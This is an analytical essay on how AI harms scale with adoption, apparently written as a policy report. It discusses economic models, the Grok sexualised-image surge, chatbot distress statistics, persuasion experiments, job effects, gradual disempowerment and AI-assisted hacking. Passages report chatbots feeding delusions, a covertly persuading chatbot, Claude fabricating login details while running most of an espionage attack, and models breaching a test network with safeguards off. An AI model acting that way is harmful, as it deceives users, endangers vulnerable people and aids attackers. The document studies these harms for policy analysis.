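| Threshold share | Date if k is 0.3 | Date if k is 0.5 | Date if k is 0.7 |
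|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | mid-2030 | end of 2028 | spring 2028 |
| 75% | early 2034 | early 2031 | late 2029 |
| 90% | late 2037 | spring 2033 | mid-2031 |

Adoption reaches a small threshold share many years before it reaches 50%. The logit of one in 100,000 is about -11.5, so with k at 0.5, adoption takes 11.5/0.5, or about 23 years, to grow from one user in 100,000 to half of users. In an economy with six million firms, one in 100,000 is 60 firms. Adoption grows almost exponentially at that end of the curve, by about 65% a year, so each tenfold cut in the threshold share means adoption reaches it about 4.6 years earlier.

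A harm also needs a model capable of it, so it cannot occur until that capability exists and enough people have adopted AI. For a few-user harm, enough people have almost certainly adopted AI already, so only a lack of capability can hold it back. For a harm with a threshold share of 90%, slow adoption would hold it back into the 2030s even if the capability appeared tomorrow.

If capabilities jumped tomorrow, a harm that requires 20% of businesses to use AI could occur without any new adopters, because more than 20% already use it. But it might not occur until existing adopters trusted AI with the relevant work.

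These dates depend on three assumptions. The first is that every business will eventually use AI, which two data points can't test. A ceiling of 60% fits them equally well, but it gives a k of 0.61 and moves the halfway date to about the end of 2029, and adoption never reaches 90%. With a ceiling of 40%, adoption would never reach half of businesses.

The second assumption, that k stays constant, has some support. According to EIG, AI use under the Census Bureau's older and narrower question rose from 4.6% of firms at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, which also gives a k of about 0.5. Businesses expect slightly slower growth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that 25.0% of them now use AI and 28.2% expect to within six months, whereas the curve gives 30%. But current use is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months ago, so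 their forecasts may be too low again. However, k could easily fall, because growth has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees, which make up most American businesses.

The third assumption is that firms can stand in for users. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives an employment-weighted adoption rate of 32% for last winter. With the same k, that rate would reach 50% by about the middle of 2027, a year and a half before the unweighted share of firms does. Business surveys provide little evidence about harms that need few users, because their samples don't include criminal gangs.

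The 23-year figure describes the shape of the curve and is not a historical estimate or a forecast. Taken literally, it would mean that one business in 100,000 used AI in about 2006, long before any of the models that people now worry about. The example shows how far apart in time two harms can be when one needs half of all firms to use AI and the other needs only a handful. It doesn't show how likely either harm is.

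### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption

If a harm grows with use, governments could try to limit it by slowing adoption. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) work out what pace of adoption would be best for society. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, an event they call a disaster.

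After a disaster, only the sectors using the technology suffer damage. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because people can do more harm by misusing a more capable system. Some sectors also can't switch back to what they used before. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that secondary schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed students' learning.

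Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but every quiet year is mildly good news. If μ is the current probability that a disaster is still to come, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, then μ changes at the rate:

-λ × μ × (1 - μ)

This is the logistic formula with μ decreasing over time. In the example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to arrive, so λ is 0.05. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%.

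A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain this year is greater than its expected loss from a disaster. That loss is μ × λ × η multiplied by the cost of being stuck, where η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman set η at one half and assume that yearly damage ranges from one to five times what a sector produces. They compare two versions of the new technology with an old one that improves by 2% a year. Their formula gives these results:

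| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors that should have switched, if the technology improves 2.6% a year | The same, if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

So the best pace is very slow at first, and full adoption takes about 40 years for the slower-improving technology and almost 60 for the faster-improving one. The better technology should take longer because its damage grows with its quality, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years sacrifices little in comparison.

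The long delay depends on their assumption that the damage is severe enough to wipe out a sector's entire output. When they allow the damage to be smaller than that, the odd result reverses, and faster improvement justifies faster adoption. They also advise caution about their conclusions because nobody knows the true values of the model's inputs.

Left to themselves, firms would adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Disinformation on social media, for instance, could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for the platforms. A tax on using AI would slow adoption in every sector, but a single rate couldn't make the most dangerous sectors adopt last. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a "regulatory sandbox" could do this by letting sectors where little can go wrong adopt freely while the rest wait until the technology has a better record.

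### Gans's reply

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about harm as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. They think this is reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledge, however, that early adoption might speed up learning or add to the risk. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls their assumption "lab learning" and shows that the case for delay depends on it.

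In his alternative, society can find out whether AI is harmful only by using it. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible users who have adopted it, so a government that keeps adoption at zero never finds out.

For example, suppose full adoption would bring benefits of $1 billion a year, with a 60% chance that it would also do $2 billion of damage a year. The first year has an expected loss of $200 million, so a government that ignored what it could learn from adoption would refuse. But a year of full adoption would show whether AI does the damage. If it did, the government would stop. There is a 40% chance that it would not, and then the second year would bring another $1 billion, worth perhaps $900 million today. That adds $360 million to the expected value, so adopting at once is worth $160 million on average,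 even though AI is more likely than not to be harmful.

The answer changes if adoption can't be undone. With the same numbers, full adoption would then lose $380 million on average, because society would be stuck with a harmful technology in the second year too. If the chance of harm were 50%, it would be best for half of the possible users to adopt at first. Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversibility is a reason for an optimistic government to hold back. A pessimistic government might still allow some adoption to learn.

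Some harms probably appear only with use. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, gives worker replacement as an example of a harm that is hard to assess without real deployment. Gans adds that laboratory tests might show that a new social media algorithm was harmless in the short term but miss its wider effects on behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology guide notes that most observers did not foresee how common AI companions would become, or that chatbots' flattery would contribute to "AI psychosis", in which chatbots seem to feed users' delusions. Many people had expected AI to manipulate elections, but by 2025 this had not happened.

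Learning from use doesn't usually require much use, though. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000 each year, a million users will produce about 100 cases, and the next billion will mostly produce more cases of the same kind. Gans's assumption that the chance of detection rises in step with adoption therefore seems too favourable to a rapid rollout. Letting a small share of users adopt quickly would capture much of the benefit he describes, provided that someone then checks what happened to them.

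### Harms outside both models

In both models, damage is zero if nobody adopts AI and increases with the number of adopters.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model fits few-user harms badly, even though they include AI-aided cyberattacks among the dangers they have in mind. In their equations, a sector that avoids the new technology is safe from it, but criminals can use AI to attack a hospital that has never bought an AI product. A government that learns of the danger can order hospitals to stop using AI, but it can't expect a criminal gang to obey, especially if the gang has downloaded an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers.

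Gans's argument for learning by doing also fails for harms that need few users, so for these harms testing before release is worth more than experience after it. A limited trial reduces the damage done while people learn about bad contracts, because a tenth of the users do about a tenth of the damage. But one attack on a payroll company does the same damage whether the model has a thousand other users or a billion. A trial among honest firms would also reveal very little about what a criminal could do with the model.

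Neither model includes harms that begin inside the developer. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology improves at a steady rate whether or not anyone uses it, and the improvement itself does no damage. They set the chance of disaster at 20% by doubling a figure of about 10% from a survey of AI experts. That survey asked about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and some of this risk might not depend on adoption. In a footnote, Gans links most of the concern about catastrophic harm to future artificial general intelligence, not to current AI.

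The omission matters for policy. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives, including Acemoglu, signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No discernible pause followed, according to an article in Business and Finance. Gans treats the letter as a call to delay adoption, but a pause in training is a different measure. Slower adoption would give society more time to deal with bad contracts, but a laboratory could keep building more capable models for its own use. A pause in training would delay those models for everyone, including the laboratory's own staff.

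## Have harms that grow with use kept pace with adoption?

If nothing else changes, a harm that grows with use should rise in step with the number of users. So far, the number of users has been a poor predictor of harm. Sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok multiplied within days, with no matching rise in the number of people who could use it. More than a billion people use chatbots, yet AI persuasion has had no clear effect on an election. White-collar employment in the United States began to fall when few businesses used AI, so either AI can cause some job losses before businesses widely adopt it, or it didn't cause these losses.

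### Grok and the ban on "nudification"

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. Any user could ask it to alter a photo, and it would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photos. Interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up fourteenfold from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

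The Times used two AI models to sort 525,000 of these images, one to identify images of women and the other to identify sexual images, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, classified a random sample of 20,000 images and found that 65% were sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center scaled this up to the 4.6 million images Grok made in eleven days. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

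The researcher Genevieve Oh made a third count by tracking Grok's account for 24 hours, as reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The three estimates are fairly close when converted to hourly rates.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 6,700 |
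| The New York Times | 9 days | Sexualised images of women | 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days | Sexualised images of anyone | 11,400 |

With a sample of 20,000, the Center's 65% has a sampling error of less than one percentage point, so most of the gap between its figure and the Times's probably comes from different definitions. The Center included men and children, and it counted swimwear as revealing clothing. SpaceDaily pointed out that the Center also did not say how many of the images were made without the subject's consent. The lower figure is therefore safest: at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or about 200,000 a day. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. Grok posted that many images in about five hours, though a video takes more work to make.

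Software for undressing people in photos already existed, but X made it easy and public for people who already had accounts. In the harm formula, N hardly changed while h, the share of users who cause harm in a given period, jumped. X reported record engagement that week, but it was already far too big for its users to have increased fourteenfold. Most users didn't have to take part to cause this much harm. The estimates count images, not the people who requested them, and if each person requested ten, 180,000 people could have produced all 1.8 million.

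Because one company controlled the feature, that company could also withdraw it quickly. On January 8, X limited image creation to users who paid for certain features, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later, it stopped everyone from using Grok's public account to create images of real people in revealing clothing. But Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual images in private.

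Legislation took much longer. The European Union's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect on December 2, 2026, eleven months after the surge. That was quick for a European law, partly because legislators could add the ban to an existing bill to amend the EU's AI Act. The European Commission had proposed that bill in November 2025, before the scandal, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026).

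The ban covers apps designed to undress people, and it also applies to companies that sell a general-purpose system without reasonable measures to prevent this use, as Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

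Enforcement may be weak at first. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises a Politico report, cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators meant to enforce the AI Act, fifteen months after the deadline. The ban may work better against a large company like X, with a lot of turnover to lose, than against a small website that can reopen under another name.

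### Chatbots and people in distress

Grok's images were public, so outsiders could count them. Harm in private conversations is much harder to measure, and the best figures come from the company that might be causing it. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. Some users fall into more than one group.

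ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent roughly 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. At today's 1.2 billion users, the same rates would give 840,000 and 1.8 million.

The true numbers could be quite different, because even a small error rate can greatly change the count of a rare condition. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one user in 5,000 for psychosis or mania, 160,000 of the 560,000 would be false positives. The system also misses some real cases. Even the clinicians judging the chatbot's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

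More importantly, these are estimates of how many users are in distress, not of how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Some people in any large population are psychotic or suicidal, and a chatbot might help one of them find a doctor and feed another's delusions. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to compare people who use chatbots heavily with similar people who don't, and OpenAI's weekly rates don't allow that comparison.

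The same publication gives some evidence that harm need not grow as fast as use. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of guideline-breaking responses by 65% in difficult conversations about mental health. ChatGPT's weekly users have since increased by half. If the improvement lasted and people in distress still use ChatGPT as often, the number of such responses would be about half what it was before the update (0.35 × 1.5 = 0.53). This estimate relies on OpenAI's own guidelines and measurements.

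However, this improvement came when hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT. On more than 1,000 test conversations that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty, the earlier version of GPT-5 met the guidelines 27% of the time and the updated version met them 92% of the time. OpenAI did not add emotional reliance and psychiatric emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models until that October announcement.

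How long people talk to a chatbot may matter more than how many people use it. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had sometimes failed to block harmful content and needed to be more reliable in long conversations. It later reported over 95% reliability on a set of long, difficult test conversations about self-harm. A person who confides in a chatbot for hours every night is at greater risk from such failures than an occasional user.

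Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, Tech Policy Press reported that month. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped people towards suicide or violence or failed to discourage them. Private plaintiffs have filed more than a dozen other lawsuits over alleged harms. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

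These lawsuits allege, but do not prove, that ChatGPT caused deaths or delusions. The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of how common the harm is. Most people who are harmed never sue, and publicity or a change in legal strategy can increase filings even if the rate of harm is falling.

### Why persuasive chatbots have changed so few minds

AI can persuade people very effectively in experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped to choose the topics and could win £1,000. The debaters moved opinion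 by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Most of this advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI systems replied almost instantly with messages of nearly 300 words, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than coached debaters. Persuasion increased with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

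AI also changed what people did with their money. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a professional fundraiser. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers. In their AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor had repeated a prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Donating part of a £1 bonus is at most a mild case of acting against one's own interests, but the result makes the prediction look less likely to hold.

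However, these participants were paid to sit through a conversation about a political issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

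Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users debate it. The covert chatbot could argue only when a user mentioned the policy, and most people presumably don't ask chatbots about economic policy often.

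The two studies are compatible. Both show that people change their minds after long conversations about a political issue with a persuasive AI, and the second suggests that such conversations seldom happen on their own. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21-point change faded at the same rate, about 3 points would remain. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

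A 1-point effect might still matter if a company applied it to everyone who used its chatbot. If 60% of voters used the chatbot and each became one percentage point more likely to support a policy, support would rise by 0.6 points, enough to decide a very close referendum. But trying this would be risky, since the company would have to keep its instruction to the chatbot secret from staff, outside testers and users for weeks.

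Political campaigns have had trouble getting people to talk to their AI agents. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political said the firm had sent more than 3 million texts before the 2026 midterm elections, which led to about 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI agents. Even if every conversation were as effective as the open conversation in the experiment, they would win over about 7,000 people, or one for every 400 texts. Some of those people would change their minds back before election day.

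AI-generated political advertising doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't need a reply. Spending on it rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million in the 2026 midterms, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Republicans sponsored most of the ads, but Democrats won in a landslide. Republicans might have done even worse without the ads, so the result doesn't prove that the ads failed. But it shows that a large increase in use can be weak evidence of harm. Many of the ads were too absurd to believe, and some voters may have found them manipulative.

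*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI's success in persuasion studies has carried over to the real world. Some influence may have gone unnoticed, especially where foreign governments wanted to hide it. But the main limit on AI persuasion so far seems to be people's attention, which doesn't automatically grow with better models or more users. That could change if people began to rely on chatbots for most of their news, since political subjects would then come up every day.

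### Jobs

Few firms report that AI has led them to cut jobs. Among firms that used AI in the Census Bureau survey behind *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 66% used it to help staff with their tasks, and only 2% had reduced employment. Since 18% of all firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, the AI users that cut jobs were about one in 280 of all firms.

The same study found that employment tended to fall at firms that had built AI into their business functions or invested in it for their operations. Once the economists controlled for these factors, individual workers' use of AI for their own tasks was not associated with falling employment. Firms that used AI more broadly also tended to perform better, which counts against the explanation that struggling firms are more likely both to automate and to cut staff. If the association is causal, job losses will depend less on how many firms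 have adopted AI than on how far they have reorganised around it.

National employment figures look more worrying. In November 2026, Axios reported that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to an estimate by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people who were never hired, not to layoffs, and mention AI as a possible cause.

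Firms hiring fewer people could help reconcile this estimate with the Census survey. A firm that used to take on ten graduates a year and now takes on six may not think it has cut jobs, particularly if it dismissed nobody. But the timing is a problem for any explanation based on firms' use of AI. In April 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and GPT-4 had been out for a few weeks. Even at the start of 2024, only 4.6% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

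Other causes fit the timing better. The Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates steeply since March 2022, which makes expansion more expensive, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. A count that starts at the peak includes the reversal of that hiring. Comparing with the earlier trend avoids this problem but assumes that white-collar jobs would have kept growing as they did before 2020. If growth would have slowed anyway, for example because firms were moving office work abroad, some of the missing 1.5 million jobs would probably never have existed.

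Employers could also cut hiring because of AI that they aren't yet using, since the return on hiring someone depends on how long the job will last. Suppose a firm would spend $60,000 on recruiting and training a junior analyst, then gain $25,000 a year from her work after paying her salary. If she does the job for four years after training, the firm gains $100,000 and should hire her. If the manager expects AI to take over the job after two years, the expected gain is only $50,000, which is less than the firm would spend on recruiting and training, so it should not hire her.

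Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for firms and workers putting less into developing human skills because they expect machines to replace them. The resulting shortage of skilled people then makes the machines more necessary. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes a similar process with the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they believe a sound bank will fail, and so cause it to fail. Graduates would likewise be out of work even if the managers who turned them away were wrong about what AI will soon do.

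A sudden gain in capability could therefore reduce hiring within months even if adoption continued at its present pace. The effect is limited, because a firm that needs accounts done this month can't give the work to software that might be ready in two years. Anticipation of better software should mainly affect trainees, who take longest to repay what they cost, and permanent posts more than temporary ones. It should affect firms that don't use AI as well as those that do, whereas if software were already doing the work, the fall in hiring would be concentrated among its users. National totals can't separate these explanations, but individual firms' hiring records might.

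Call centres are a better place to look for direct replacement, because chatbots already answer routine questions. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that global call-centre employment had grown for more than a decade before peaking in December 2023, and had since fallen 5.3%. That is a fall of about 2% a year. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but it may have other causes, such as customers doing more for themselves in apps.

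The effect on workers has been uneven. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call-centre workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Yet the Philippine industry association says its contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times. That figure covers more than call centres, and work may still be moving to the Philippines from richer countries even as the global total shrinks.

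Firms may also have only just begun to replace these workers. Among Ramp's customers, AI spending on customer service surged only after June 2026, long after call-centre jobs began to decline. If that spending replaces people, the slow decline so far would be a poor guide to the next few years.

### Gradual disempowerment

A person who loses a job loses income, but if nearly everyone lost their jobs, people could also lose their influence over society. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Voters and consumers exert some control deliberately, but a government also relies on citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, which gives it a reason to look after them even between elections.

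A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong interest in schools, hospitals and a contented workforce, and a general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If AI did most of the work, the revenue would come mainly from taxes on AI companies' profits. The government would then lose less by neglecting its citizens and more by offending those companies. People could still vote, but the companies could use their growing wealth to influence politicians' decisions and voters' beliefs.

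This can happen without any AI system seeking power or anyone intending it. Each firm replaces people because its competitors do, and firms that insist on close human oversight become slower and more expensive than the rest. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually leave people unable to influence the decisions that determine whether they have food and land. They call this outcome an existential catastrophe.

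The process needs very wide adoption, because people keep their leverage for as long as the economy can't run without them. Workers who still do an indispensable tenth of the work might even gain power for a while. In a simplified projection in the paper, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete, so rising pay would not show that people were safe. AI is in use for only about 6% of American working hours in 2026, mostly alongside a person, so the United States is still a long way from that level of adoption.

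The share of firms using AI is a rough measure of how close people are to losing influence over institutions in general. They could lose influence over a particular institution much sooner if it came to rely on AI for the jobs that had given them leverage. For instance, a tax office that no longer employs anyone who understands how it assesses tax has little choice but to trust its software, even if most shops in the country have never bought AI.

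The main objection is that a gradual process gives people time to notice and respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, argues that people will understand the problem much better once it has begun and could use AI to help solve it. It adds that people would still own the companies and the computers. If wages disappeared, the income would go to the owners of capital, so a small group of people might become extremely powerful while everyone else lost influence. The critique considers this much more likely than the disempowerment of everyone, unless the AI systems are misaligned.

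Jedlička also argues that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest and organised resistance. He expects serious social conflict over AI, with different countries adopting it at different speeds, and thinks a smooth slide into dependence is unlikely.

The response to Grok partly supports this objection, since public anger led to restrictions within two weeks and a European ban within a year. But the victims were easy to identify, and few people defended what happened to them. Gradual disempowerment would offer a benefit at almost every step, such as a cheaper service or a faster decision, and the people best placed to stop it would often profit from it. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors adds that even if everyone had an AI that faithfully represented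 their interests, these AIs might not solve the problem of collective action. A firm that knew where the process was leading could still lose its customers if it alone stopped.

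## Do attackers take up AI faster than defenders?

The quickest attackers take up AI faster than defenders do. In 2026, criminals and foreign spies began using a new AI hacking tool about a month after its developer published it, while some of the banks they attacked still lacked basic protections such as a second login check. Most criminals seem to take up AI slowly and unevenly, much as businesses do. But a few people can carry out AI-assisted hacking, so slow adoption by most criminals doesn't protect anyone from the fastest ones.

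A company that wants to use an AI agent usually has to approve the purchase, train its staff and check that it is complying with the law. An attacker can skip these steps. Unreliability, which keeps agents out of many offices, is also a much smaller obstacle for attackers. An agent that did bad work 19 times out of 20 would be of little use to a freelance client, because finding the one good piece of work would take too long. But an attacker whose agent fails to break into 19 companies out of 20 has still broken into one, and can easily tell which.

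Defenders have to protect every system they own. Suppose a company has 200 systems connected to the internet, and at any moment each has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one system has one is 1 - 0.99^200, or 87%. Halving the rate of flaws lowers this only to 63%. An attacker with time to examine a single system would almost always pick one without a serious flaw, but AI agents make it practical to examine all 200.

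### What AI models can do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken in without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

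AISI's earlier simulations contained a planted way in, but Zero Energy did not, so the models had to do original security research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. But these prices are low enough that an attacker could afford to try again after a failure.

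The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and the network had automated protection but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder. A setup error let the models start with more access than AISI intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most real companies' networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned that the result does not prove AI can break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But the NCSC also said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

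Eight months earlier, the most capable model AISI had tested was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it was so good at hacking. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, so the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. It assessed the model's ability to find software flaws separately from its ability to exploit them.

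Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 sets of test tasks and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at exploiting software flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered selected organisations up to $100 million worth of use of its models to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much funding. Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned.

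This difference matters for the balance between attackers and defenders because both benefit from finding flaws, but exploiting them is mainly useful to attackers. A working exploit does help defenders somewhat, by proving that a suspected flaw is real and saving them from investigating false alarms.

### What criminals have done with AI

AI had done little to change ordinary cybercrime by late 2025. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and found that criminals used AI mostly for things they had already automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. Beginners gained little from AI coding tools because they could already get ready-made attack software. The posts contained almost no discussion of using AI agents to run criminal operations.

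Hughes and his colleagues compare cybercriminals to small start-ups that have no investors and struggle to share reliable information. Criminals don't go through compliance reviews, but they still have to learn what a new tool is good for, with less help than a legitimate business would have.

A second study found long delays before some fraud communities first mentioned AI. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 373,000 posts and comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark-web forum. Only 0.3% mentioned AI, and 62% of those were in the hacking community. The first mention in the community devoted to banks came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the money-laundering community came after 27 months. Mentions are a rough measure of use, because a fraudster can use a chatbot without discussing it, and many people discuss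 tools they never use.

Official figures suggest that AI-enabled fraud is a small but costly part of online fraud. According to Sundriyal and colleagues, the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about it in 2025, with reported losses of over $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. Losses from all cyber-enabled crime in the United States were $16.6 billion the year before, so AI-enabled fraud was perhaps a twentieth of the total. The true share could be much higher, because many victims cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote to them.

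Forums also reveal little about professional gangs and government hackers, who don't need to ask for advice there. In September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Knutsson's *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine* reports that Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes made up login details. Still, at least one well-resourced group was already using AI for most of an espionage campaign while forum users were debating whether it could write decent code.

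Such methods became much more widely available in 2026. In July, a developer published ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents to probe a network for weaknesses. He intended it for companies testing their own defences, but attackers were using it by August, according to IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks*. The developer withdrew it on October 8 after reports of abuse, but copies kept circulating. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, though nobody knows how many belonged to criminals.

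The FBI warned on November 13 that the AI hacking tool ARTEX let people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once. In the fastest cases, they gained high-level access less than three hours after choosing a target. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that South Korean police arrested seven people suspected of attacking more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX, and stealing about 8.2 million records. That is more than a million records per suspect, yet seven more users are too few to noticeably change the results of an AI adoption survey.

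Most targets seem to have escaped. In the largest campaign, attackers tried to enter the systems of more than 2,250 organisations through a backup service those organisations all used, and security researchers identified at least 162 that were compromised, or about 7%. The 2,250 figure refers to attempts, as IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains, though some news reports wrongly treat all 2,250 as victims. These attackers benefited from a success rate that almost any office would reject in an AI system.

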